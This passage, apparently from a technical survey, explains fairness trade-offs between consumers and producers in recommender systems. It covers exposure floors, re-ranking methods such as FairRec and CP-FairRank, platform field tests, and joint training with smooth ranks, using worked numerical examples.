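To measure the size of these effects, Greenwood and colleagues built a recommender for arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication. The items were 14,307 computer science papers from 2020, and the consumers were 20,512 authors who had also posted papers earlier. They valued each match by how closely the wording of the new paper's abstract resembled that of the author's most similar earlier paper. These scores only weakly predicted which papers the authors went on to cite (adjusted R² = 0.09).

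The researchers drew random samples of 200 papers and 500 authors and computed the best allocation at 50 levels of strictness. They then repeated this with clusters of authors who had similar interests. The worst-off author lost fairly little on average with floors of up to about 90% of the maximum, but the loss rose steeply beyond that. The loss was larger in the clusters, which is consistent with the first theorem.

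The harm to new consumers did not get worse in the same way. The researchers treated 10% of the authors in each sample as new and estimated their tastes by averaging those of the other 90%. Wrong estimates hurt these new authors badly, but on average the price of misestimation did not rise as the floor became stricter. Even without a floor, the worst-off new author did so poorly under wrong estimates that a floor could do little further harm. A stricter floor mainly reduced what the platform could have given that author with accurate estimates, which narrowed the gap between the two outcomes.

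This result depends partly on the choice of fairness measure. In smaller tests with 20 papers and 40 authors, the researchers replaced the lowest utility with the sum of the three lowest, and then with Nash welfare, the sum of the logarithms of everyone's utilities. In both cases, the price of misestimation did rise when the floor was close to its maximum. The basic finding about similar tastes held under both measures, and also when items benefited from any exposure, whether or not the consumer was interested.

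### Why longer lists cost more

Greenwood and colleagues' model recommends one item to each person, but most platforms show several. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) studied lists of one, five and ten items. They kept the relevance scores fixed and chose which k items each consumer would see, treating all places in the list as equally visible. Each producer had one item, and a producer's utility was the number of lists that included its item. The floor was a fraction f of the highest utility the platform could guarantee to all producers.

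The experiments used film ratings from MovieLens (943 consumers and 1,680 films), product reviews from Amazon (10,000 consumers and 10,000 products) and an artificial dataset called SimRec (1,000 consumers and 1,000 items). For the two real datasets, a neural network trained to estimate relevance reached a precision of 97%, meaning nearly all of its top ten suggestions counted as relevant. This is far higher than recommenders usually achieve on items people haven't seen yet, so the test may have included items the model already knew they liked.

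With one item per consumer, even the strictest floor barely changed average consumer utility. This is expected for MovieLens, where 943 recommendations cannot cover 1,680 films, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. The result is more informative for the other two datasets, which have as many consumers as items, because any floor above zero requires each item to go to exactly one consumer.

With ten items per consumer, the strictest floor reduced average utility by 15–25%, depending on the dataset. Elsewhere, the paper gives a range of 10–30% for lists of five or ten items. The table shows the relevance of four items to four consumers in a small invented example that illustrates why list length matters.

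| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Consumer 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Consumer 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Consumer 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Each consumer has a different favourite, so with one item each, every item appears once and no consumer loses relevance. With two items each, the best lists have a total relevance of 4 × 1.7 = 6.8, but A and B appear three times each and C and D only once. The strictest floor now requires every item to appear twice. C and D must each be shown to a second consumer, which replaces an item of relevance 0.8 with one of relevance 0.2. The total falls to 5.6, a loss of 18%.

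Producer fairness worsens consumers' recommendations more when lists are longer, because the floor on each item's appearances rises with the number of places to fill. An item that must appear once can go to the consumer who likes it most, but if it must appear ten times, it also has to go to nine other consumers, some of whom may not like it much. The strictest floor is especially restrictive in the Amazon and SimRec data, where equal numbers of consumers and items mean that every item must appear exactly ten times, however many people want it.

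According to Seputis and colleagues, a recommender can be fair to producers without leaving consumers worse off partly because there are many more consumers than producers. They imagine a music service with 1,000 listeners and ten artists, where every listener can hear their favourite while each artist reaches at least 100 people. This works only if tastes are diverse. If all 1,000 listeners prefer the same artist, guaranteeing each artist 100 listeners means recommending someone else to 900 of them.

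### Which consumers bear the cost

In the four-consumer example, a platform that considers only average utility has no basis for choosing who gets the unwanted items. If it gives D to Consumer 3 and C to Consumer 4, each of them loses 35% of the relevance of their list, while Consumers 1 and 2 lose nothing. If it gives D to Consumer 1 and C to Consumer 4 instead, total utility is still 5.6, but fans of the popular items and fans of the niche ones share the loss equally, with each pair losing 18%.

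To choose between such allocations, Seputis and colleagues apply CVaR (short for conditional value at risk) to groups of consumers. They first calculate each group's loss relative to the best lists its members could have had:

loss of group g = average over its members of (1 − relevance of the list / relevance of the best possible list)

They then choose the allocation, together with a threshold τ, that minimises

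CVaR = τ + Σ over groups of max(loss of group − τ, 0) / ((1 − α) × number of groups)

Only groups whose loss exceeds τ add to the sum. At the best τ, the formula gives the average loss of the worst-off fraction 1 − α of groups. With ten groups and α = 0.8, this is the average loss of the worst-off two. With α = 0, it is the average over all groups. In the four-consumer example, a high α would favour the second allocation, because its worst-off pair loses 18%, compared with 35% in the first.

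The researchers split MovieLens consumers into nine groups by favourite genres and Amazon consumers into 18 groups by product categories, and gave SimRec ten groups of very unequal size. When they maximised average utility or the utility of the worst-off individual, disadvantaged groups received recommendations that were 20–40% less relevant than those for advantaged groups. CVaR consistently narrowed these gaps with little loss to other groups.

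In the tests that compared solution methods, α was 0.95. With 18 groups or fewer, 5% is less than one group, so CVaR equals the loss of the worst-off group. Every group also counts equally, however small, so a few people with unusual tastes can determine the allocation for everyone.

### When spreading exposure increases sales

Seputis and colleagues also required the allocation's expected sales value to be at least a fraction θ of the highest possible. They calculated this value by adding up relevance × item value over all recommendations. They then simulated purchases in which each consumer bought a recommended item with a probability equal to its relevance, and each item sold out after one sale.

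Moderate floors for producers, at about 30–60% of the maximum, increased both the share of items sold and the total sales value. The share of items sold rose largely because stock was limited. If a shop has only one of a coat and recommends it to 100 people, it can sell at most one. Recommending different coats gives it more chances to make a sale. Limited stock is realistic for second-hand goods (Seputis also works for Vinted, a second-hand marketplace), but not for songs or films, which never sell out.

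The gain in sales value has a weaker basis. The researchers had no prices, so they assumed that an item's value was inversely proportional to its popularity. Moving exposure to less popular items therefore meant promoting items they had assumed were more valuable. They acknowledge that this result is not direct evidence about revenue on a real marketplace.

### How well faster methods approximate the best allocation

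Choosing whole items for thousands of lists can take a long time, so the researchers compared an exact solver with three faster approaches. The first allows fractions of an item, solves this relaxed problem and rounds the answer. The other two use gradient descent to adjust the allocation. The augmented Lagrangian increases the penalty on any constraint the allocation keeps breaking, while the other method uses fixed penalties. The table shows consumer utility for 500 consumers and 500 products from Amazon, with a floor at half its maximum.

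| Method | 10 items per list | 25 items per list |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Relaxation and rounding | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Fixed penalties | 0.92 | 0.90 |

If a score of 1 means the best possible list, as these values suggest, half the maximum floor costs consumers only about 5%.

The relaxation may do so well because the problem is close to an easy one. If the aim is simply to maximise average utility, it is a transportation problem, a type of assignment problem whose relaxed version always has a best solution in whole items. The gradient methods were about 1.5 times as fast as the exact solver on larger problems, but they sometimes broke the constraints. For lists of ten, randomly rounding the augmented Lagrangian's solution left 7% of producers below the floor.

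### Evidence from platforms

Tests on real platforms have mostly found little or no loss to consumers, but they involved much smaller changes than the strictest floors in these models would require.

*Towards a Fair Marketplace* (Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues, 2018), one of the first studies, used past Spotify listening sessions to estimate how alternative recommendation policies would have performed. It found policies that were substantially fairer to artists "without noticeable decline in user satisfaction", and proposed adapting the policy to how much each listener tolerated such changes. A user study of music recommendations by Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues suggests one reason the loss may be small. Promoting less popular music made recommendations less familiar but did not reduce satisfaction. The unfamiliar music gave listeners a sense of discovery, which could even increase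 their satisfaction. A fall in predicted relevance may therefore overstate what consumers lose.

LinkedIn tested a fairer ranking of job candidates on recruiters for three weeks in 2018. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) reports that the new ranking made the gender balance of results reflect that of the qualified candidates in more than 95% of searches, nearly three times as many as before. The test covered hundreds of thousands of recruiters and found no statistically significant change in how many messages they sent or how many of those messages candidates accepted. LinkedIn then introduced the ranking for all recruiters. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020) describes a similar live test on a social network that suggests people to connect with. Giving infrequent members more exposure brought them more invitations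 and connections, with no statistically significant change for frequent members.

Another LinkedIn study, *A Framework for Fairness in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Basu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020), offers weaker evidence. It simulated a network of 1,000 members in two groups. When each member saw ten suggestions, re-ranking reduced one group's share of the benefit of being recommended from 71% to 54%. The balance between the two groups as viewers hardly changed, but viewers may still have lost something, because the balance would stay the same if both groups lost equally.

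*Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a test on the short-video platform Kwai of a system that looks for suitable viewers for each new video. The system matches each upload with 200 viewers and gives it a bonus in their rankings. These matches accounted for only 2% of all exposure. After 21 days, the number of creators posting each day was 2.9% higher than under the old system, which already favoured new videos with little exposure. The paper reports that the number of daily viewers and their watch time did not fall, but gives no figures, so there may have been a small loss.

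Kwai's test also shows how hard it is to measure effects on both viewers and creators. If all viewers could see all creators, the new system would affect creators in the comparison group too. Kwai therefore split the creators as well as the viewers, and showed each group of viewers only videos by creators in the same group. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a live test of how such a split affects viewers. When the share of creators available to a group fell from 70% to 10%, people engaged less with new and little-seen posts. The number of brief views barely changed, but people watched fewer posts to the end. Both of Kwai's groups had a reduced catalogue, so the comparison between them may be fair, but the new system's effect on viewers could differ with the full catalogue.

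Spreading exposure seems to have helped consumers in a more recent field test. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, worked with Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off shifts. Workers save job listings as favourites and get a notification when the employer posts a shift. The existing recommender promoted the listings that workers were most likely to save, but many of these had few shifts. The new recommender limits the exposure of such listings and favours employers with unfilled shifts. In simulations, it raised the share of active job seekers who found work for a given day from 57.6% to 70.0%.

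Timee then made it the default in Aomori prefecture from 12 January to 11 February 2026, with neighbouring Iwate as the comparison. The number of matches rose and fewer listings had very little exposure, while workers saved about the same number of listings each day. Each recommendation was also more likely to lead a worker to save the listing, apparently because workers saw the same listings less often. The share of shifts filled did not detectably rise, which the researchers attribute to the short trial, since lists of favourites take time to change.

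Recommending a shift that someone else has already taken benefits neither side, so consumers can gain when the platform moves that exposure to other shifts. However, Sekiya and colleagues were trying to fill more shifts, not to give employers equal exposure. Their trial also compared only two prefectures, so a local change in labour demand could explain some of the difference.

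## How can exposure be shared out after relevance scores are fixed?

A re-ranking method takes the relevance scores as given and decides which items each consumer sees and in what order. An item's exposure depends on every consumer's list, and even ten items can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. Re-ranking methods differ mainly in how they avoid searching through every possible order and in what they guarantee consumers and producers.

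### Solving for position probabilities

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, choose a table of probabilities instead of an order. The entry P_ij is the chance that item i appears at position j. Each row adds up to 1 because every item must go somewhere, and each column adds up to 1 because every position holds one item. If u_i is the relevance of item i and v_j is the weight of position j,

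expected quality = Σ over items i and positions j of P_ij × u_i × v_j

exposure of item i = Σ over positions j of P_ij × v_j

Both are linear because each is a sum of the unknown probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number. If the fairness rule is linear too, the problem is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. Equal average exposure for two groups is a linear rule, and so is exposure in proportion to each group's average relevance.

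Suppose one firm sells items A and B, with relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and another sells item C, with a score of 0.7. With a patience of 0.5, the three positions have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The order A, B, C gives the first firm's items an average exposure of 0.75 and C only 0.25. If both firms must get the same average exposure per item, the best table is:

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
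|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |

The platform still needs rankings to show people, which it can get from the table with the Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition. The procedure finds an order in which every placement has a probability above zero and gives that order the smallest of these probabilities. It then subtracts that probability from each of the order's placements in the table and repeats until nothing is left. Here, the order A, C, B gets 5/6 and C, A, B gets the remaining 1/6. The platform draws one of the two for each visitor with these probabilities. Expected quality falls from 1.475 to 1.433, a loss of 3%.

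Item B is now always last, although its firm gets its fair share of exposure on average. Singh and Joachims can prevent this by treating each item as its own group, which adds a constraint for almost every item.

"Fairness of Exposure in Rankings" gives an example with six job applicants whose relevance scores differ in steps of 0.01, with three men just ahead of three women. Sorting by score gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. Requiring equal exposure lowers the total DCG only from 3.819 to 3.803. But if the women's scores were close to zero, the same rule would produce the same rankings and lower the DCG by about a fifth. A rule that ties exposure to relevance would adapt to the scores, but the position weights can make it impossible to satisfy. Adding items that belong to neither group can make it possible to satisfy again.

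Singh and Joachims solve the problem for one ranking at a time. A recommender can do better by balancing exposure across all consumers, because it can then show each item to the people who want it. However, a joint programme for 1,900 listeners and 2,500 artists would need a table of probabilities for each listener, with about 12 billion probabilities in total. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) proves that a list with k places needs only k columns in each table, which would cut the total to 48 million for lists of ten.

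Wang and Joachims (2021), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, add fairness to groups of consumers by replacing average quality with a function that gives more credit for improving the lists of a badly served group. The same table can break down into different sets of rankings, some more varied than others, so they also consider diversity when choosing among them.

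### Letting consumers take turns

*FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) treats recommendation as a problem of dividing goods. For m consumers, n items and lists of K items, the first phase of its algorithm makes K × m / n copies of each item, rounded down. Consumers then take turns, each getting the remaining item with the highest relevance score for them that they don't already have. The second phase removes the limit on copies and continues the turns until every list is full.

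Take three consumers, four items and lists of two, with these relevance scores:

| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cleo | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Ordinary top-two lists would show A and B to everyone and C and D to nobody. FairRec makes one copy of each item, because 2 × 3 / 4 rounds down to 1. Ana gets A, Ben gets B, Cleo gets D, and Ana gets the last copy, C. Ben and Cleo each need one more item, which can now be any item, so Ben gets A and Cleo gets B. Items A and B each appear twice, and C and D once.

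Total relevance falls from 5.0 to 4.2. Ben loses nothing and Cleo loses 18%. Ana loses 29% despite going first, because she had to take the leftover copy. She values Ben's list at 1.7 and her own at 1.2. Without item A, Ben's list would be worth 0.8 to her, so the lists satisfy envy-freeness up to one item.

Patro and colleagues prove that every item appears at least once and that at least n − K items get their full number of copies. The rest can get fewer if the next consumer in line already has every item with copies left.

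They also state that the lists are always envy-free up to one item, but this is not true for longer lists. For two users, Ana and Ben, the proof assumes that anything Ben receives in one round was available to Ana in the round before, which overlooks the rule that Ana cannot receive an item she already has. Suppose there are six items and lists of four, so FairRec makes two copies of each item. Ana values A, B, C and D at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and E and F at 0. Ben's order of preference is C, D, A, B, and Cleo's is C, D, E, F.

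| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C |
| 2 | B | D | D |
| 3 | E | A | E |
| 4 | F | B | F |

Ana's list is worth 1.7 to her, and Ben's would be worth 3.0 to her. Without A, Ben's list would be worth 2.1 to her, still more than her own, so the guarantee fails.

Such cases may be uncommon. In tests with data from Google Local and Last.fm, average envy under FairRec was close to that under ordinary top-K lists, and consumers lost little relevance. The gain for producers depends on the size of the catalogue. With 11,172 consumers and 855 businesses in New York, lists of 20 guarantee each business 261 appearances. With 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists on Last.fm, lists of 20 guarantee each artist only two appearances, and lists of nine guarantee none.

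FairRec also counts first place and twentieth place as equally valuable, and it builds everyone's lists at once, which suits emails better than a website where people arrive one by one. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) adds a step that swaps lists between consumers to reduce envy. *TFROM* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives higher positions more weight, adds up exposure over all of a producer's items, and has a version that responds to each request as it arrives. A producer's fair share can depend on the number of its items or on their total relevance. The method also aims for every consumer to lose the same proportion of NDCG.

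TFROM uses a greedy heuristic, which makes the best choice at each step without checking the final result. *FairSort* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that greedy re-rankers could still leave some consumers with much worse lists than others. FairSort instead moves each producer's items up or down every list at a speed that depends on how far the producer is from its fair share. It uses a binary search to find how far the items can move before a consumer's NDCG falls below a guaranteed minimum.

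### Adding bonuses and penalties to the scores

Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo (2024), in *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization in Recommender Systems*, present a simpler method called CP-FairRank. It extends the same researchers' earlier work, which Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo (2022) published as *CPFair*. Both versions choose K items per consumer to maximise

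total relevance − λ₁ × consumer gap − λ₂ × producer gap

The consumer gap is the NDCG of an advantaged group minus that of everyone else. The advantaged group is either the most active 5% of consumers or the 20% with the most popular items in their histories (the "mainstream" group). The producer gap is the exposure of the most popular 20% of items minus that of the rest. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each gap counts.

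Each recommendation adds a fixed amount to the gaps, so the algorithm can sort each consumer's items separately. It adds λ₂ to the score of every less popular item and subtracts λ₂ from the score of every popular one. With a λ₂ of 0.05, a popular item drops from 0.60 to 0.55 and a less popular one rises from 0.52 to 0.57, so the less popular item now ranks higher. A similar term raises the scores of suitable items for disadvantaged consumers and lowers them for advantaged ones.

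Rahmani and colleagues tested four recommenders on eight datasets, measuring accuracy on interactions held back from training. Average accuracy rose from 0.2832 to 0.2868 when they corrected for both the consumer and producer gaps, but fell to 0.2756 when they corrected only for the producer gap. Relevance scores are only estimates, so re-ranking can produce a better list. Wu, Cao and colleagues had argued that re-ranking can never improve recommendation quality, but they measured quality with the same scores that produced the original lists.

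The results behind the average differ widely. The table shows NDCG and the share of recommendations that went to popular items, before and after re-ranking for both gaps. Epinions is a review site, and PF, NeuMF and VAECF are three of the recommenders.

| Data and recommender | Advantaged consumers | NDCG | Popular items' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions, NeuMF | Active | 0.0447 → 0.0455 | 99% → 99% |
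| Last.fm, VAECF | Active | 0.0560 → 0.0561 | 77% → 73% |
| Epinions, PF | Active | 0.0321 → 0.0313 | 83% → 61% |
| Epinions, VAECF | Mainstream | 0.0444 → 0.0388 | 92% → 59% |
| Last.fm, VAECF | Mainstream | 0.0555 → 0.0470 | 78% → 38% |

In these cases, accuracy held up where producers' exposure barely changed, but fell by 3% to 15% where less popular items gained a lot of exposure. The accuracy gain in the first row came from the consumer term, which alone raised NDCG to 0.0456.

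The method's objective also rewards reversing a gap after it has closed, because the gaps keep their sign. In the last row, NDCG for mainstream listeners fell from 0.078 to 0.011 while everyone else's rose from 0.050 to 0.056. With another recommender on Last.fm, the active listeners already had slightly worse lists than the others (0.039 against 0.042). CP-FairRank widened the difference to 0.030 against 0.044, and the paper's combined fairness score counted this as an improvement. Penalising the absolute size of each gap would remove this incentive, but the simple sort would no longer solve the problem, because the right bonus would depend on everyone else's lists.

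### Giving priority to the worst-off

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, reject gaps as a target altogether, because a system can close them by making people worse off. They compare generalised Lorenz curves instead. To draw one, sort people from worst-off to best-off and record the running total of their utility. Suppose three consumers could have any of these utilities:

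| Utilities | Running totals |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 6, 12 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 7, 12 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2, 4, 6 |

The second option is better than the first, because its running total is never lower and is sometimes higher. The third is perfectly equal but worse than both. Do and colleagues call an allocation fair if no other allocation improves the consumer curve or the item curve without worsening the other.

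To find such allocations, they maximise a welfare function in which each extra unit of utility counts for less the more someone already has. One version uses logarithms:

welfare = (1 − λ) × Σ over consumers of ln(utility) + λ × Σ over items of ln(exposure)

The weight λ sets the balance between the two sides. Other functions can replace the logarithm to give the worst-off more or less priority. Every function in the paper's family provably leads to an allocation that is fair by this definition.

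The solution method, called Frank–Wolfe, uses gradients, but they are gradients with respect to the allocation and leave the recommender unchanged. At each step, the algorithm calculates how much welfare would rise if a consumer paid a little more attention to an item:

adjusted score = (1 − λ) × relevance / consumer's current utility + λ / item's current exposure

It sorts each consumer's items by this score and mixes the new lists with the old ones, giving the new lists a weight of 2/(t + 2) at step t.

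Consider again the shop with 100 consumers and two items, whose relevance scores are 0.51 and 0.49 for everyone, with a patience of 0.5. The items are few compared with the consumers, so λ has to be high to make a difference. With λ = 0.9, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| | First item on top | Exposure of each item | Adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% of lists | 100 and 50 | 0.0765 and 0.0829 |
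| After step 1 | 33% | 66.7 and 83.3 | 0.0817 and 0.0763 |
| After step 2 | 67% | 83.3 and 66.7 | 0.0786 and 0.0787 |

The second item starts with the higher adjusted score because it has so little exposure, and the new lists therefore put it on top. This overshoots, and the next step moves partway back. After two steps, the scores are almost equal and further steps would gain little. Each step needs only one sort per consumer, which makes the method practical when the joint linear programme would be far too large.

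Do and colleagues tested their method on about 1,900 Last.fm listeners and 2,500 artists. When the Gini index of exposure was 0.5 or less, it gave listeners more total utility than FairRec did at the same level of inequality. The worst-off quarter of listeners did about equally well under both methods, so the gain went to the other listeners. When they measured inequality by the standard deviation of exposure instead, a method that penalises the standard deviation directly did better than theirs.

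The paper also shows, with a constructed example, that aiming for exposure in proportion to relevance can make exposure less equal and consumers' utility lower than using any of the welfare functions would.

Helping the worst-off can greatly reduce total utility. In a simulation with 13,000 Twitter users, where each person both receives recommendations and appears in other people's, giving the worst-off the strongest priority raised the total utility of the bottom 10% from 120 to 280. The total for all users fell from about 17,000 to 6,400.

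### When producers want different things

All of these methods treat exposure as equally valuable to every producer. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, argue that a new brand may mainly want people to see its products, while an established one wants sales. Their method, EquityRank, gives each producer its own value for a view, v, and for a sale, s:

producer's gain = Σ over its recommended items of exposure × (v + relevance × s)

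Suppose two sellers each get 100 views and one view in ten leads to a sale. If both value a sale at 10, but only the first values a view, at 1, their gains are 200 and 100. Each producer also has a target, and the system is fair if all producers reach the same proportion of their targets. EquityRank sorts items by

relevance + α × B × (v + relevance × s)

where B is positive for producers who are behind and negative for those who are ahead, and α sets the importance of fairness. This score is the gradient of the overall objective with respect to the item's exposure. The platform can update B after each visit, so the method works for live requests. It protects the average quality of consumers' lists but has no term for fairness between consumers.

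Tu and colleagues compared EquityRank with older methods they had adapted to the same goal. On Amazon data for musical instruments, EquityRank's lowest unfairness score was 0.101, only slightly better than TFROM's 0.106. On beer reviews, a simple rule that picks the producer furthest behind and then that producer's most relevant item scored 0.002, far better than EquityRank's 0.024. EquityRank was clearly better at giving producers the mix they wanted. For musical instruments, the correlation between the relative value each producer placed on sales and the mix it received was 0.69, compared with 0.12 or less for the other methods.

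These tests used random numbers for the producers' needs because the datasets do not record them. A real platform would have to ask producers what they need, and they would have a reason to exaggerate. Tu and colleagues suggest negotiating the targets and mention that merchants who pay higher promotional fees could expect greater returns. If targets were based on fees, a perfect fairness score would mean only that each merchant got what it paid for.

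### Strengths and limits of working with fixed scores

Re-ranking needs only a table of relevance scores, so it works with any recommender, including one bought from another company. Engineers can change λ or the minimum exposure without retraining the model, and can switch the re-ranker off if something goes wrong. LinkedIn used this kind of re-ranking for job candidates in its live system. Because the rules are explicit, researchers can prove guarantees about them, although FairRec shows that the proofs need checking.

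These guarantees apply to the estimated scores. If the estimates are wrong, a re-ranker can recommend items to people who don't want them, as happens to new consumers whose tastes a platform misjudges. Do and colleagues add that clicks and likes are only indirect evidence of what people want, and that a welfare function needs scores that are comparable between people. If a model gives one person higher scores than another for equally good matches, the welfare function will misidentify who is worst off.

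*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) builds the uncertainty into the linear programme. Its fairness constraints depend on how likely each item is to deserve a high position, so an item that might be the best gets some chance of appearing at the top. The platform must estimate those probabilities, which is difficult for items with little data.

Relevance scores are likely to be least accurate for the items that re-ranking is supposed to help. Suppose a film would delight 50 people, but there is so little interaction data for it that the model gives it a score of about 0.2 for everyone. A re-ranker can guarantee the film 50 appearances, but it can't use these scores to identify those 50 people. Rahmani and colleagues give this lack of data as a reason not to set λ₂ too high. Their method also selects only from each consumer's original top N items, so a film outside everyone's top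 N would get no exposure.

Extra exposure produces new training data. But if the model still trains only for accuracy, it may relearn the same bias toward popular items, and the re-ranker will have to keep correcting it.

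## How can relevance scores and exposure be learned together?

Joint learning adds a fairness loss to the recommender's training, but sorting items by score makes this loss hard to minimize with gradient descent. Suppose film A has a relevance score of 0.75 and film B has 0.27. Raising B's score to 0.70 changes neither film's exposure because A still ranks first, but raising it to 0.76 moves B to first place. A loss that depends on exposure is therefore flat almost everywhere, with jumps where two scores cross. The gradient is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps, so gradient descent can't use it to decide how to change the scores.

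Researchers learn relevance scores and exposure together by replacing the ranks with a smooth approximation, estimating the gradient from randomly drawn rankings, or building a fair allocation problem into the model.

### Smooth ranks

If the top place counts as zero, an item's rank is the number of other items that beat it. A smooth rank replaces each of these yes-or-no comparisons with a value between 0 and 1. In Multi-FR, Wu and colleagues first turn a consumer's relevance scores into probabilities, with each item's probability p proportional to e^(score). They then calculate

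smooth rank of item i = Σ over other items j of σ((pⱼ − pᵢ) / τ)

where σ is the logistic function and τ, the temperature, sets how gradual the comparison is. For three items with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.1 and a patience of 0.5, the results are:

| Probability | Comparisons with the other two | Smooth rank | Exposure | Exposure from exact ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
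| 0.6 | 0.047 + 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.953 + 0.119 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 + 0.881 | 1.87 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The approximation is close, and a small change in any score now changes every exposure slightly.

A higher temperature brings the smooth ranks closer together. At τ = 1, they would be 0.80, 1.02 and 1.17, and the three exposures would be nearly equal. A lower temperature makes the ranks more accurate but can shrink the gradient almost to zero. If the third item's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11, its smooth rank improves by about 0.01 at τ = 0.1, but by only about four billionths at τ = 0.01. Wu and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

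Multi-FR's consumer loss applies the same idea to the raw scores, with ranks that start at 1:

smooth DCG = Σ over items of relevance / log₂(smooth rank + 1)

The published formula uses the model's own score where it should use the item's true relevance, which is probably a mistake. The model ranks items by that score, so if the score also served as the true relevance, every list would score as almost perfect and there would be no gap between groups to close. Wu and colleagues use the smooth version of NDCG only for training and test the system with ordinary NDCG.

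### Adding randomness that gradients can pass through

Training for fair exposure also needs a stochastic ranking policy. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability of a whole ranking is a product of one choice after another. With the probabilities above, the chance of drawing the three items in order is

0.6 × 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.45

Averaged over all six possible orders, the expected exposures are 0.78, 0.60 and 0.37, which are more equal than those from the fixed order.

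A random draw is another step without a gradient, so the system moves the randomness outside the model by using Gumbel noise. This noise is a random number equal to −ln(−ln u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the system adds separately drawn noise to each score and sorts the results, each ranking occurs with exactly its Plackett–Luce probability. In the example, the second item overtakes the first when its noise is larger by more than ln(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.69, which happens a third of the time. The system can then treat the drawn noise as a constant and calculate smooth ranks from the noisy scores, and the gradient passes through them as before.

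Each draw gives only a rough estimate of expected exposure. In a single ranking, the first item's exposure is typically about 0.28 away from its average of 0.78. Averaging over 100 rankings, the number Wu and colleagues use per consumer in their 2022 paper on joint measures of fairness, reduces the typical error to 0.03. Too few draws can also distort the loss. Suppose two equally relevant items take turns at the top, so that each gets the average exposure of 0.75 it deserves. In any one ranking, one item has an exposure of 1 and the other 0.5, so a squared loss calculated from single rankings would always be 0.25² = 0.0625 per item, although the policy is perfectly fair. Losses for groups suffer less from this problem because the errors partly cancel when the system averages over many items and consumers.

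The method requires a lot of computation. Each ranking of all 3,706 films in the larger MovieLens dataset takes almost 14 million pairwise comparisons. With 32 consumers in each training batch and 100 rankings per consumer, a single update would take about 44 billion.

### From the embeddings to the loss and back

In the two-film example, the consumer's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), film A's is (0.8, 0.3) and film B's is (0.2, 0.9). Suppose the films belong to different groups and both count as relevant, so each has a target exposure of 0.75. The table shows the whole calculation, without noise, before and after one step of gradient descent on the fairness loss alone. The temperature is 0.1, the patience is 0.5 and the step size is 1, which is much larger than usual.

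| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's embedding | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.81, 0.19) |
| Film A's embedding | (0.80, 0.30) | (0.66, 0.28) |
| Film B's embedding | (0.20, 0.90) | (0.34, 0.92) |
| Relevance scores | 0.75 and 0.27 | 0.59 and 0.45 |
| Probabilities | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| Smooth ranks | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| Exposures | 0.94 and 0.53 | 0.79 and 0.63 |
| Fairness loss | 0.085 | 0.016 |

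To find the step, the computer works backwards through the chain and multiplies the rates of change at each stage. B has too little exposure. A lower rank number would give it more, a higher probability would lower the rank number, and a higher score would raise the probability. The product is 0.154, which is the rate at which the loss rises with the difference between the two scores. The gradient for film B's embedding is minus this number times the consumer's embedding, so the step moves B's embedding towards the consumer's and A's away from it.

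The step has not changed the order of the two films, so if the platform sorts by score, A still comes first every time and real exposure does not change. The smaller gap in scores matters only if the platform draws its rankings at random, in which case B's chance of coming first rises from 38% to 47%.

The step also affects other people. B's new embedding raises its score for everyone with tastes like this consumer's, whether or not they would enjoy the film. A fairness loss for groups contains no information about who wants what, and in the 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues warn that it cannot teach a recommender relevance. They therefore trained a recommender to minimise

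II-F + α × GG-F

where II-F rewards exposure for the items that each individual wants, GG-F compares groups of consumers with groups of items, and α sets the weight. On both MovieLens datasets, raising α from 0 to 1 improved GG-F significantly, with no statistically significant loss in II-F or NDCG. This is direct evidence that joint training can improve fairness between groups on both sides at little cost, at least for a modest weight.

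### Why large catalogues flatten the ranks

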